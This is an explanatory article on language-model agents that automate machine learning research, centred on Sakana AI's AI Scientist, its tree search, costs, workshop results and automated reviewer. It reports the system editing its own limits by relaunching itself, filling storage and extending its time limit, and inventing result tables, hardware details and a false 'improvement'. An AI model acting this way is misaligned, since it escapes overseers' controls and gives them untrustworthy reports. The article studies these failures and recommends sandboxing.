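# End-to-end automated machine learning research by language-model agents

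## What it takes to automate a machine learning study

End-to-end automated machine learning research uses language models to take a study from a topic to a finished paper. Machine learning is the part of computer science in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Since 2024, several groups have built systems that propose a hypothesis, write the code, run the experiments, draft the paper and review it. The best known is the AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. Reviewers at a 2025 workshop scored one of its papers above the acceptance threshold.

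Attempts to automate science predate language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces them to DENDRAL, a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred molecular structures from chemical data, and to King's own robot Adam, which formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them in an automated laboratory. Adam made discoveries, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) notes that people engineered its logical model of the organism, its assays, its search space and its hardware in advance. A general language model needs much less preparation because it can already read papers and write programs.

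### Models, agents and scaffolds

A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts how it continues. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The model processes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of a word. Developers train it on very large amounts of text, including a good deal of computer code, so it can write working scripts as well as prose.

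A language model by itself only returns text. It cannot run the scripts it writes, and it keeps nothing from one session to the next. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop. Software sends the model a task, the model replies with an action, such as a command to start a training run, and the software carries out the action and returns the output. The cycle repeats until the work is finished or the budget runs out. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies tools, memory, instructions and an order of work. In a research system, the scaffold might require a literature search before any coding, cap the hours per experiment, or pass the draft to another model for criticism.

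*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) uses the word "harness" for this layer and collects evidence of how much an agent's performance depends on it. On a set of 50 mobile programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one scaffold and 12% in another. On the hard tasks of CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published computational results, GPT-4o solved 21.5% with a task-specific scaffold and 6.7% with a general-purpose one. The mobile programming comparison did not hold computing power equal, so some of that gap may reflect differences in computing power rather than scaffold design. Even so, a research agent's score applies to one model in one scaffold, and changing either can change the score.

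### One small study, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new penalty term helps a small network generalise, that is, perform well on examples it did not see in training. The network classifies small images. Training adjusts its weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible, and the penalty adds a second part to that number:

total loss = error on the training images + λ × penalty

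The setting λ controls the strength of the penalty. A common penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which discourages large weights. The new penalty might instead discourage neurons in the same layer from responding to the same inputs.

The researcher first needs a hypothesis that could turn out false, such as "this network will classify unseen images more accurately with the new penalty than with the common one." "The penalty improves learning" is too vague, because almost any outcome could count as support. One remedy is to write down beforehand what the main result must look like to support the hypothesis. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperClaw*, built a research system that registers the terms of its main result before it starts testing.

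The next step is to search the literature, because the same penalty may exist under another name, or someone may have tried it and found a basic reason why it fails. Lones (2021), in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, advises doing this search before any other work, since a researcher who leaves it late has to explain when writing the paper why the study repeats earlier work.

The new penalty then needs a baseline, the existing method to compare it with. The common error here is to tune the new method more carefully than the baseline. Both depend on hyperparameters, which are settings chosen by the researcher rather than learned in training, such as λ or the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training). If the researcher tries thirty values of λ for the new penalty and leaves the old one at its default, the new penalty may win only because it was tuned. Professionals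 make this mistake too. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) re-tested eleven optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights in training. Earlier papers had reported speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over the standard optimiser, AdamW. Tuning only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe made it up to twice as fast on a small model. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion weights.

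Before training anything, the researcher divides the images into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set. Lones's rule is to set the test data aside at the outset and use it once, at the end. Leakage is the error of letting information from the test set reach the model or influence the choice of model. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) ranks it as the most common cause of inflated results. Even an honest researcher can cause leakage by checking the test score after each change and keeping the changes that raise it, which makes the test set part of the training.

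Each configuration then needs several training runs with different random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed can differ in accuracy by more than the effect under study. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs lies on average about one and a half standard deviations above the mean, so a useless penalty will look good if its best run is compared with the baseline's average. Trying many variants has a similar effect. With twenty independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

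*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured the effect of such errors by running correct and faulty versions of the same procedure on 2,047 tabular datasets. It compared their AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reporting the best of ten seeds added 0.045 on average, and choosing among models by their test scores added 0.040. Rescaling the data with statistics from the whole dataset, an error that textbooks stress, changed AUC by at most 0.005. The seed effect disappeared in datasets of 5,000 rows or more, and whether the figures carry over to images and text is an open question. They are still a reason for concern about agents, which can easily run many variants and keep the highest score.

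Suppose the version with the penalty performs better. It may also have trained for longer, which could explain the gain. An ablation removes one part of a method and keeps everything else fixed to find out what that part contributes. Here, the researcher would remove the penalty and keep the longer training schedule. Ablations can also leak information from the test set. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses a published image recognition paper whose ablations used the test set many times.

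The write-up should report the failed settings along with the successful ones, and the researcher should release the code, logs and data behind it. Without them, a reader cannot tell, for example, that the paper describes five seeds but the code ran only three. Automated systems have produced worse mismatches. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the developers of Denario, a system that writes papers in several disciplines, list fabricated data among its failures. Finally, the paper goes to reviewers, who seldom run the code and often disagree with one another.

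### Why machine learning came first

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the AI Scientist, concentrates on machine learning because machine learning experiments typically run entirely on a computer. In chemistry or biology, an automated researcher needs robots, materials and instruments, and King points out that a wrong command there can damage equipment or create a hazard. A faulty training script usually wastes some computing time and produces an error message that an agent can read and act on.

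General models had also become good programmers. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the best score on MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine learning competitions, rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026. On Terminal-Bench Science, a 2026 set of 70 tasks from real research workflows, scores rose more steeply across recent models, from 10% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 53% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 65% for GPT-6 Astra.

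The field also has many goals, such as higher test accuracy or shorter training time, that a program can score. An agent can change the code, read the new score and try again hundreds of times unsupervised. Open-ended research has no such score, because the researcher must also decide what to test and what would count as an answer. In the penalty study, a program can score accuracy, but not whether the penalty was worth testing or whether the explanation for its success is right.

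*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building a language model for mathematics and search, rates how independently AI could work on each part of the project. It places running experiments at the fourth of five levels, where AI plans and carries out work within goals that people set, and designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms at the second. These ratings are one team's impressions, but they fit the view that machine learning became the first target for research automation because its experiments are easy to execute, however difficult its ideas may be.

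### Degrees of autonomy

An assistant does one limited task on request, such as finding papers on penalty terms or writing the training script, while the researcher makes every decision about the study.

A system that a person steers can work for long stretches between instructions. In the most autonomous arrangement that *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) describes, the researcher provides an idea, a plan, a measure of success and a list of what has already failed. The agent then implements, runs and analyses experiments for hours or days, and keeps a report up to date for the researcher to review. The guide warns that an agent may pursue an unproductive direction for too long, particularly when the plan lacks detail.

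A system that runs unaided takes a topic and returns a paper. The same software can often run with or without human help. PaperClaw, for example, can go from a field of study to a manuscript alone, or let a person step in at any stage. Autonomy therefore depends on the particular run as much as on the product. It is also separate from quality. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that need not follow from an agent's capabilities, and King observes that a system at the top of the autonomy scale could still produce trivial or incorrect work.

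Researchers grade these systems by different criteria. King's six levels, from 0 to 5, measure how much people intervene in the scientific process. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) also considers who has the authority to accept a result. On its scale of L0 to L4, the AI Scientist reaches only L2, alongside coding tools, because people still verify the findings and take responsibility for them, even if the pipeline runs without interruption.

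Calling a system "end-to-end" thus means that it automates the middle of the process. Gusev and Bernal Neira tabulated what people supplied to the main automated research systems. Every earlier system had at least one of these: a problem that people chose, a dataset or search space that they built, an objective that a program could score, a fixed stopping point, or a person who corrected the science. For the AI Scientist, people name the subfield and set the computing budget. The budget affects the science, since Yamada and colleagues found that their automated reviewer gave papers higher scores when the system could run more experiments.

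People also choose among the outputs. For the workshop trial, Yamada and colleagues picked the most promising results at each stage and ended with three manuscripts, whose text and code they left unaltered. They argue that without this filtering the system would have produced the same papers among others, at greater total cost. That reasonably supports crediting the system with the papers, but the success rate among the three is not an estimate for everything it generates. A user without the time or skill to choose would get the unfiltered output.

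Gusev and Bernal Neira went further in their own runs, which were mostly in theoretical fields. They gave groups of agents a scope, papers, computing tools and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced more than the two researchers could check. The researchers found no major error in the part they had reviewed, and estimated that checking the rest would take months.

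### Workshops and main conferences

Computer scientists publish their most prestigious work at conferences rather than in journals. At a main conference such as the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), several reviewers score and comment on each submission, and a senior researcher called an area chair weighs the reviews and recommends whether to accept it. ICLR accepted 32% of submissions to its main programme in 2025.

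A workshop is a smaller event attached to a conference, usually on a single theme, with its own organisers and a lower bar for accepting papers. Conferences can be selective about which workshops they host. NeurIPS (2026), another of the field's leading conferences, accepted 102 of the 477 workshop proposals it received that year, after reviewers had considered factors such as the quality of the organisers and speakers. But each workshop then typically issues its own call for papers, so the conference's prestige is weak evidence of how strictly the organisers select them. The ICLR 2025 workshop that received the AI Scientist's papers, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", accepted 70% of submissions.

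At that acceptance rate, a paper had to rank above roughly the bottom 30% of submissions, whereas a main-conference paper had to rank in the top third of a different and probably stronger field. This workshop also wanted studies of ideas that had failed. If the new penalty had made no difference to accuracy, a careful explanation of why could have suited the workshop well, but would have been less likely to be accepted at the main conference.

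### Kinds of evidence

Judging the quality of automated research involves several questions, which call for different kinds of evidence. Automated reviewers can score thousands of papers at low cost, and their scores help show whether a manuscript resembles those that conferences accept. Developers' own results indicate what a system can do under conditions its builders chose. Blind review by people can establish whether a paper persuades specialists who do not know its origin, though they may never open the code. Someone has to re-run the experiments or audit the logs to check that they took place and support the conclusions. Experts who know the earlier work can best judge whether a sound result is new. Automated research can also be compared with results that human researchers reached, using either a score or the original researchers' judgment. Use inside AI companies helps show how much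 research work people hand over to agents when they need the results themselves.

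## How the AI Scientist turns a topic into a paper

Sakana AI released the first AI Scientist in August 2024 and the second in April 2025. Yamada and colleagues described both in *Nature* in March 2026, after a year and a half of development by Sakana AI's count. They differ mainly in their experiments, since the template-based 2024 version edits a working experiment that people supply, while the template-free 2025 version writes its own code and searches over many variants of it. Both pass their papers to the Automated Reviewer, a language model that scores papers by conference guidelines. The company's October 2026 system, the Agentic Scientist, has a different design.

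### From a template to a list of ideas

In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) began each run with a template, a folder containing code for a small training run, a script that draws graphs, and a blank paper in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They built three templates. The first trains diffusion models on sets of points in a plane. These models learn to turn random noise into samples resembling their training data. The second trains a small language model on texts such as the works of Shakespeare. The third is for studying grokking, in which a network's accuracy on unseen examples jumps long after it has fitted its training examples.

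A template fixes the datasets, the baseline and the measures of success before the system starts, so any flaw in it carries over into the papers that follow. The diffusion template that Yamada and colleagues print trains a single model on each dataset, so it gives no estimate of how much the scores vary with the random seed. It also computes its evaluation loss on the same 100,000 points it trains on.

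The system then builds an archive of ideas, starting from one or two simple examples by the developers, such as changing the learning rate. For each new idea, the model receives the template code and the existing ideas, and proposes another that needs no further data. It returns a title, an experimental plan, and its own scores from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. It has three rounds to revise the proposal. Lu and colleagues designed the archive to also hold the review scores of finished papers, so that later ideas could build on earlier results. In their experiments, however, they generated all the ideas first to save time, so later ideas drew on earlier ones but not on their results. They observed that the model tended to overrate its ideas, and that different runs, and even different models, often produced very similar ones.

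To discard known ideas, the model can search Semantic Scholar, an online index of research papers, for up to ten rounds. Each query returns the top ten papers with their abstracts. The developers prompt the model to be "a harsh critic for novelty", but an idea passes if the model has searched and found no paper that overlaps significantly with it. A badly worded query can miss such a paper and so help the idea pass. Few ideas failed; Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 146 of its 154 ideas across the three templates, and GPT-4o passed all 51 of its ideas on grokking. Since each model judged its own proposals, these rates are weak evidence of how original the ideas were.

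### Experiments and the journal

For the experiments, the system uses Aider, an open-source coding assistant that lets a language model edit an existing program's files. Aider plans up to five experiments and changes the template's code for the first. The scaffold runs the code for up to two hours. If the code crashes or runs out of time, the scaffold sends the error to Aider, which can try to fix it up to four times. After a successful run, Aider receives the results, writes notes in an experimental journal, revises the plan and prepares the next experiment. After the last experiment, it edits the plotting script and describes each graph in the notes.

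This repair loop catches only the errors that stop a program. Code that implements the wrong method but runs to the end still produces results, so Lu and colleagues advise people to check the implementation by hand before trusting them. With the language-modelling template, a few ideas scored better because they leaked information from the later tokens that the model was supposed to predict.

The system's comparisons with the baseline are also weak. The scaffold gives Aider the baseline's results, with an instruction that it need not rerun the baseline. The system can therefore try five versions of its own method without ever tuning the baseline, an imbalance that Wen and colleagues also found in human research on optimisers. Lu and colleagues add that, with so few experiments, the system struggled to control for the number of weights, the amount of computation or the running time. After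 changing the loss function, it sometimes compared the new loss with the baseline's old one as if they were the same quantity.

### Writing the text

Aider fills in the blank paper one section at a time, from the introduction to the conclusion, using the notes and graphs and leaving the related work until later. The system then has 20 rounds to search Semantic Scholar for papers to cite, and for each paper it writes a short note on where and why to cite it. The scaffold copies the bibliographic entry from the index, which keeps the entry correct but cannot ensure that the paper is relevant. After a further pass to remove repetition, the scaffold compiles the document and returns any errors to Aider for up to five rounds of correction.

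The greatest danger at this stage is that the system writes claims that no experiment supports. An early version of the writing prompt required confidence intervals and ablation studies in every paper. When the system had not run the ablations, it sometimes invented an entire table of results. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues told the model to include only results it had observed. But no program checked the finished text against the logs, and the system still invented details such as the hardware it had used.

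### An example: "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising"

Lu and colleagues examined one paper closely, which the system wrote with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the diffusion template. The task was to train a network to remove noise from points, so that from pure noise it could reproduce a shape such as a circle or a dinosaur. In its sixth round of ideas, the model proposed splitting the network into a "global" branch for the overall shape and a "local" branch for the details. It gave the idea 9 for interestingness and 8 each for feasibility and novelty. The new network computed:

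output = w₁(t) × global(x, t) + w₂(t) × local(Ux, t), where w₁(t) + w₂(t) = 1

Here x is a noisy point and t is the step in the denoising process. U is a layer meant to expand the point's two coordinates into four, to give the local branch a finer view. A small additional network sets the weights w₁ and w₂ at each step.

Much of this worked. The main results in the paper matched the experimental logs, with correct rounding. On the dinosaur dataset, the KL divergence, which measures how much the distribution of generated points differs from the true one, fell 12.8%, from 0.989 to 0.862. The system also reworked the weighting network after poor early results and drew new graphs of how the weights changed during denoising.

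Because of a subtle error in the code, the local branch received only the first two of the four numbers U produced, so it had no finer view than the global branch. The gain on the dinosaur may be real, but the paper's explanation is doubtful. Lu and colleagues suggest that the network acted as a mixture of experts, a design in which several sub-networks divide the work. The new version also has two branches where the baseline had one network, so its larger size alone might account for part of the gain.

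The text also had faults. On a dataset of two crescent moons, the KL divergence worsened from 0.090 to 0.093, but the paper called this a "3.3% improvement". The system had no way of knowing which graphics processors were used and named the wrong ones, and it guessed the version of a software library. The paper included every intermediate result, some under labels such as "Run 2", and had only nine references.

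Lu and colleagues compared the system to an early-career researcher who can carry out an idea competently but lacks the background to interpret why it worked. They have published on diffusion models, and they note that finding the generated paper's real shortcomings took some knowledge of the field. They present the paper as representative, but it may be better than most, since the Automated Reviewer gave it 5 out of 10 and the papers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from the same template averaged 3.8.

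### Yield and cost in 2024

Lu and colleagues ran each template with four models. The table adds up their results over the three templates; the costs are approximate.

| Model | Ideas | Novel, by the model's own check | Papers completed | Total cost | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 154 | 146 | 83 | $750 | $9 |
| GPT-4o | 154 | 136 | 45 | $900 | $20 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 125 | 90 | $30 | $0.33 |
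| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 108 | 72 | $360 | $5 |

The report gives a cost of $10 to $15 per paper, and Sakana AI cited $15 in its announcement. These figures appear to cover only model usage fees. A batch of about 50 ideas took about 12 hours on eight H100 graphics processors, which would have cost more than the $10 per batch spent on DeepSeek Coder. The figures also exclude the work of building a template and checking the output.

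DeepSeek Coder and Llama often left sections or results out of their papers, so the models' low prices are misleading. GPT-4o finished the experiments for 69 ideas but produced only 45 papers, largely because it had trouble writing LaTeX that compiled. Lu and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Sonnet's papers consistently the best, but they recommended treating even the better papers as hints for people to follow up rather than taking their scientific content at face value.

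### Runs that edited their own limits

An agent that can edit any part of an experiment can also edit the parts that keep it under control. In one run, the 2024 system added a command to its experiment that relaunched the system, and the number of running processes grew until a person had to intervene. In another, it saved a copy of the network's weights after every training step and used nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments exceeded the time limit, it sometimes tried to extend the limit in the code instead of making the experiment faster.

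*AI Finds A Way*, a 2026 paper that reprints some of these edits, describes the setting as a controlled sandbox, meaning an environment that restricts what a program can reach. Lu and colleagues had described it less favourably, as having "minimal direct sandboxing". Their version fits the incidents better, since a strict sandbox would have capped both the processes and the storage. (*AI Finds A Way* (2026) does mention fixed time limits for each run.)

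Aider may have extended the time limit simply because the scaffold reported timeouts to it as errors to be fixed, and a longer limit looks like a fix. The incidents are therefore poor evidence that the system had any aim beyond finishing its task, but they do show that instructions and limits offer little protection when they are in code the system can edit. Lu and colleagues do not report how many such incidents occurred. They recommend running the system in a container (an isolated software environment), blocking internet access except to Semantic Scholar, and capping storage.

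The same freedom was sometimes useful. The developers had forgotten to create a results folder in the grokking template, and the AI Scientist corrected the mistake in every run that produced a paper.

### Working without a template

The first version needed a new template for each topic, and each of its experiments built directly on the one before. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, found that this often led to short-sighted research. Their version starts from a description of a topic, such as a workshop's call for papers. The model writes a proposal with a hypothesis, related work, an abstract, a list of experiments and the main risks. It can search Semantic Scholar while it develops the idea. The prompt asks for at least one search before the model settles on a proposal, which is a low minimum for establishing that an idea is new.

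Without a template, the system also has to find data and decide how to measure success. The prompt lists ten example datasets from Hugging Face, a public repository of models and data, and people can download others and add instructions for using them. A language model defines the metrics right after the idea stage. Language models therefore produce both the hypothesis and the standard for judging it, and an unsuitable metric can affect every later step.

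A component called the experiment manager takes the study through four stages:

1. **Working prototype.** The model writes a simple version of the experiment. The stage ends when the code runs without errors.
2. **Tuning.** The system tries different settings, such as the learning rate. It moves on when training has stabilised and the code runs on at least two datasets.
3. **Main experiments.** The system carries out the research plan until it has used its budget. If runs finish far below the time limit, it suggests more complex experiments.
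4. **Ablations.** The system tests the contribution of each part of the method, again until the budget runs out.

In a supplement to the 2026 paper, Yamada and colleagues give a different rule for leaving the tuning stage, requiring the new code to beat the baseline on the chosen metrics. That rule would make a false positive more likely, because the system could keep adjusting settings until it beat the baseline by chance.

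### The tree search

Each stage is a search over a tree of experiments. Each node records one experiment: its plan, code, any error message, running time, metrics, graphs, comments from other models and a status. To create a node, a language model writes a plan and a script, and the scaffold immediately runs the script. If the script crashes, the node is marked "buggy". If it finishes, the system graphs the results and shows the graphs to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. If that model reports a problem, such as unclear labels, a missing legend or a misleading plot, the node is also marked "buggy". All other nodes are marked "non-buggy".

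A node therefore counts as non-buggy if its program ran and its graphs looked acceptable. Its experiment may still test the wrong thing. The vision model can detect a missing legend, but a clear graph of an inflated score will pass.

To extend the tree, the system picks several existing nodes and gives each a child. With a fixed probability it chooses a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise it chooses a non-buggy node and tries to improve it, by best-first search, which means always continuing from the most promising candidate. A language model decides which that is, from the metrics, the course of training and the quality of the graphs. In simplified form:

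```
for each stage (prototype, tuning, main experiments, ablations):
    start the tree from the previous stage's best node, if any
    until the stage meets its stopping rule or uses up its nodes:
        choose several parents, each as follows:
            if the tree is empty: start from the research idea
            with probability p: take a buggy node that still needs repair
            otherwise: take the non-buggy node a model rates highest
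        for each parent, in parallel:
            a model writes a plan and code for a child node
            run the code for at most one hour
            if it crashes: mark the child buggy
            else: draw graphs and show them to the vision model
                  if it reports a problem: mark the child buggy
                  else: mark the child non-buggy
    a model picks the best node
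    repeat that node with new seeds and combine the results
```

In the last line, replication nodes rerun the same experiment with different random seeds. An aggregation node then collects their results and plots the mean and standard deviation, without running any new experiments. The system keeps separate records of the tuning and ablation experiments it has already tried, to avoid repeating them.

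Yamada and colleagues used different settings for the papers they submitted to the ICLR workshop and for later experiments with newer models.

| Setting | Workshop papers | Later experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing a buggy node | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Maximum depth of repairs | 3 | 4 |
| Time limit per node | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Nodes for the prototype | 21 | 16 or 20 |
| Nodes for tuning | 12 | 16 or 20 |
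| Nodes for the main experiments | 12 | 16 |
| Nodes for ablations | 12 | 16 |

The workshop settings allowed 57 nodes in all, and a complete paper took from several hours to 15.

### A small tree, traced

Suppose the system is testing the new penalty term for an image classifier from the earlier example, and has reached the main experiments. The probability of choosing a buggy node is 1.0, as it was for the workshop papers. The numbers here are invented, and to keep the example simple, the system adds one node at a time.

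```
A  tuned baseline, 81.0% accuracy                   non-buggy
└─ B  adds the penalty; the script crashes          buggy
   └─ C  repairs the crash, 81.6%; no legend        buggy
      └─ D  repairs the graph, 81.4%                non-buggy
         ├─ E  stronger penalty, 80.9%              non-buggy
         └─ F  twice as much training, 82.3%        non-buggy
```

Node A comes from the tuning stage. The system adds the penalty to A to create B, which crashes. Because the system always repairs crashes first, it creates C, which runs but produces a graph without a legend. The vision model detects the missing legend, and the system creates D to add it. D also retrains the network, so its accuracy differs slightly from C's by chance. If the system repaired crashes with a probability of 0.2, it would have tried something else from A four times out of five instead of repairing B.

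No buggy node now needs repair, so the model compares A with D and chooses D. A stronger penalty gives E, which is worse. The system returns to D and doubles the training time, which gives F. F has the highest accuracy, and the model picks it as the best node of the stage.

Every step followed the rules, but the whole gain may come from the longer training, which the baseline never had. Running F again with new seeds would give about 82.3% again and would not reveal the problem. An ablation of training length would reveal it, but only if the model proposed it in the final stage.

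The system replicates results with fresh seeds only after the search has chosen a winner, so the search compares single runs. When a model looks for the biggest problem with a node, its prompt includes the instruction "Never criticize the lack of statistical rigor", on the grounds that the system will deal with that later. The replications give a fairer estimate for the winner, but they come too late to select a better variant that lost through bad luck.

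The coding prompt also provides places to store training and validation results, but none specifically for test results. A model may add one, since many public datasets include a test set. If it does not, the system chooses among dozens of nodes by their validation scores and may then report those same scores in the paper.

### A recorded run

The logs of one run from August 2025, which Yamada and colleagues publish as an example, show how such problems can arise in practice. The idea concerned shortcuts in learning. If most pictures of the digit 3 are red, a network may learn to recognise the colour instead of the shape. The system proposed adding a penalty to the loss:

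λ × ‖∂ℓ/∂α‖²

Here ℓ is the usual loss, α controls the image's colour, and λ is the penalty's strength, as before. The term is large when a small change in colour changes the loss a lot, so training should push the network to ignore colour. The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of digit and colour for which the network is least accurate.

Three prototypes of the method scored 69.6%, 94.9% and 95.6% on this measure. The model that summarised the stage described even the 69.6% score as a significant improvement. After tuning, the penalty scored 95.4% on coloured digits, compared with 94.4% for ordinary training. On coloured pictures of clothing, it scored 31.1%, compared with 31.5% for ordinary training.

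In the main experiments, the system added photographs and new variants of the penalty. The vision model's comment on one graph described little or no improvement on any dataset and slightly worse results on the photographs, but the overall summary of the same graphs said the photographs highlighted the strengths of one variant. Judging by the file names, several comments are also paired with the wrong graph. For example, a comment about loss curves is attached to a file named for worst-group accuracy. A model that writes a paper from this record could easily cite the wrong evidence for a finding.

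The published example from the ablation stage compares four ways of setting λ during training. None of them turns the penalty off, so the comparison cannot show what the penalty contributes. This is one of ten ablations in that run, and others may have tested training without the penalty.

### From the record to the manuscript

In the template-free system, one model first condenses the record of the experiments into summaries, and another writes a script that combines the graphs. A reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, then drafts the whole paper at once rather than section by section as before. It revises the draft using messages from a LaTeX checker and comments from the vision model, which compares each graph with its caption and the passages that discuss it, and looks for duplicate graphs.

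These checks deal mainly with presentation. The writing model works from summaries, so any failed experiments or doubts they omit are unlikely to appear in the paper. The prompts forbid invented results and citations, but Yamada and colleagues still found inaccurate citations in the 2025 papers. In *Nature*, they list other common failures, including underdeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations of the main idea and a lack of methodological rigour.

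### Models, human choices and the real cost of a paper

For the workshop papers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the experimental code, GPT-4o gave feedback and summarised results, and OpenAI's o1 helped write the manuscripts. By the 2026 paper, the developers had switched to o3 for generating ideas and criticising code, Claude Sonnet 4 for programming, and o4-mini for reviewing. They kept GPT-4o for graphs. They chose the models through small trials. In *Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*, the software commentator codepointer describes the released program as about a dozen function calls in sequence. The developers therefore set the order of the work, and the models decide what each experiment contains.

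People also decided which outputs to pursue. For the workshop, Yamada and colleagues chose two of 25 ideas in core machine learning and one of 136 in applied areas. (Their 2025 report gave a total of only around forty.) They supplied the dataset for the applied paper, on detecting crop pests. They selected the three manuscripts from 30 experimental attempts and 37 drafts. The system made eight attempts and 24 drafts for the manuscript that scored above the workshop's acceptance threshold. The developers rejected attempts whose code had errors or whose design did not match the hypothesis, and drafts with broken citations or missing figures. A node's non-buggy status does not show whether the experiment tested the idea, so the developers judged that themselves.

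This selection raises the cost of each submitted paper. An informal guide to the software, *AI Scientist-v2*, gives $15 to $20 for one run of the experiments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about $5 for writing and a few dollars for ideas, so a single pass costs roughly $25. Thirty attempts and 37 drafts would cost between $635 and $785, or about $210 to $260 for each of the three submitted papers, excluding hardware and the researchers' time. The estimate is rough, since some attempts probably failed early and cost less.

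## Whether automated reviewers can judge research papers

The AI Scientist can write papers for roughly $25 a pass, and much faster than people can read them. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that review has become the scarce resource in automated research, and they leave open how much of it agents can take over and with what error rate. They cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Sakana AI built the Automated Reviewer to score papers in bulk, and some of the company's main claims about the AI Scientist depend on those scores.

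### How the Automated Reviewer works

The 2026 version runs on o4-mini, a low-cost reasoning model from OpenAI. A program extracts the paper's text from its PDF and puts it in a prompt with the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines. The model returns scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, an overall score from 1 to 10, a confidence rating, lists of strengths and weaknesses, and a decision to accept or reject. It does this five times with the same prompt, and the reviews differ because its output is partly random. The same model then receives all five reviews with instructions to act as area chair, look for consensus and be "critical and cautious". It writes a meta-review that contains the final decision.

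The Automated Reviewer receives neither the code nor the logs. It does not search the literature, so its information about earlier work comes only from its training. It can detect when a conclusion goes beyond the results in the paper, but it cannot check whether the experiments took place. Yamada and colleagues deliberately left out the logs because human reviewers also usually judge the finished paper.

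The automated reviewer had only the text of "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", the paper on a two-branch network. It asked for more detail on how the upscaling layer affects the input to the local branch. The code was wrong at that point, because the branch received only part of the layer's output. A reviewer with access to the code could have followed up the question. Yamada and colleagues judged that the review only partly caught the paper's real shortcomings.

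### Accuracy on papers by people

To validate the reviewer, Yamada and colleagues gave it 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2024 and a second set from 2025, and compared its decisions with the conference's. o4-mini could not have memorised the 2025 decisions because they came after its training data ended.

Three measures matter most here:

- The **false positive rate** is the share of papers rejected by the conference that the reviewer accepts.
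- The **false negative rate** is the share of papers accepted by the conference that the reviewer rejects.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of the reviewer's success rates on accepted and rejected papers:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [(1 − false positive rate) + (1 − false negative rate)]

Ordinary accuracy is misleading when most papers were rejected. A program that rejected every paper would have been right on 65% of the older ones, which matches the Automated Reviewer's accuracy. Its balanced accuracy would have been 0.50, the same as random guessing.

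| Judge | Papers | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second human committee | NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Automated Reviewer | ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Automated Reviewer | ICLR 2025 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

The small drop in 2025 is within the margin of error, so memorised decisions probably did little to raise the earlier score. Yamada and colleagues conclude that the reviewer performs on par with people. It matches people in balanced accuracy but makes the opposite kind of mistake. The human committee rejected about half the papers that the other committee accepted, and seldom accepted one that the other rejected. The Automated Reviewer rejected few of the accepted papers and accepted about half of the rejected ones. About 44% of the papers in the 2025 set had been accepted, so these rates imply that the reviewer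 accepted roughly two thirds of the papers it read.

Yamada and colleagues also report that the reviewer gets a higher F1 score than people. F1 combines the share of a reviewer's acceptances that are right with the share of good papers it finds. The automated reviewer scored 0.67 on the 2025 papers, against 0.49 for people. But a lenient reviewer can get a high F1 score when many of the papers in a set were accepted. Accepting every paper in the 2025 set would have scored 0.61.

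The leniency comes largely from the choice of model and prompt. In a smaller trial on ICLR papers, adding an instruction to accept when uncertain raised the false positive rate from 0.45 to 0.88. An instruction to reject when uncertain lowered it to 0.18 and raised the false negative rate from 0.15 to 0.41, close to the human pattern, with little change in balanced accuracy. Switching models had equally large effects, with GPT-4o accepting 3% of the rejected papers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepting 74%. An "accept" from such a reviewer therefore means little without its error rates for that exact prompt and model.

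The reviewer's ranking of papers depends less on its acceptance threshold than its accept-or-reject decisions do. On the 2025 papers its AUC was 0.65, meaning it would rank a accepted paper above a rejected one about 65% of the time. Its rankings are therefore useful for comparing large groups of papers but are weak evidence about any single paper.

### How often two human committees agree

The figures for human reviewers come from an experiment that NeurIPS has run twice. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the 2014 run, in which the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about 170 of 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of these papers, and each rejected about half of those the other accepted.

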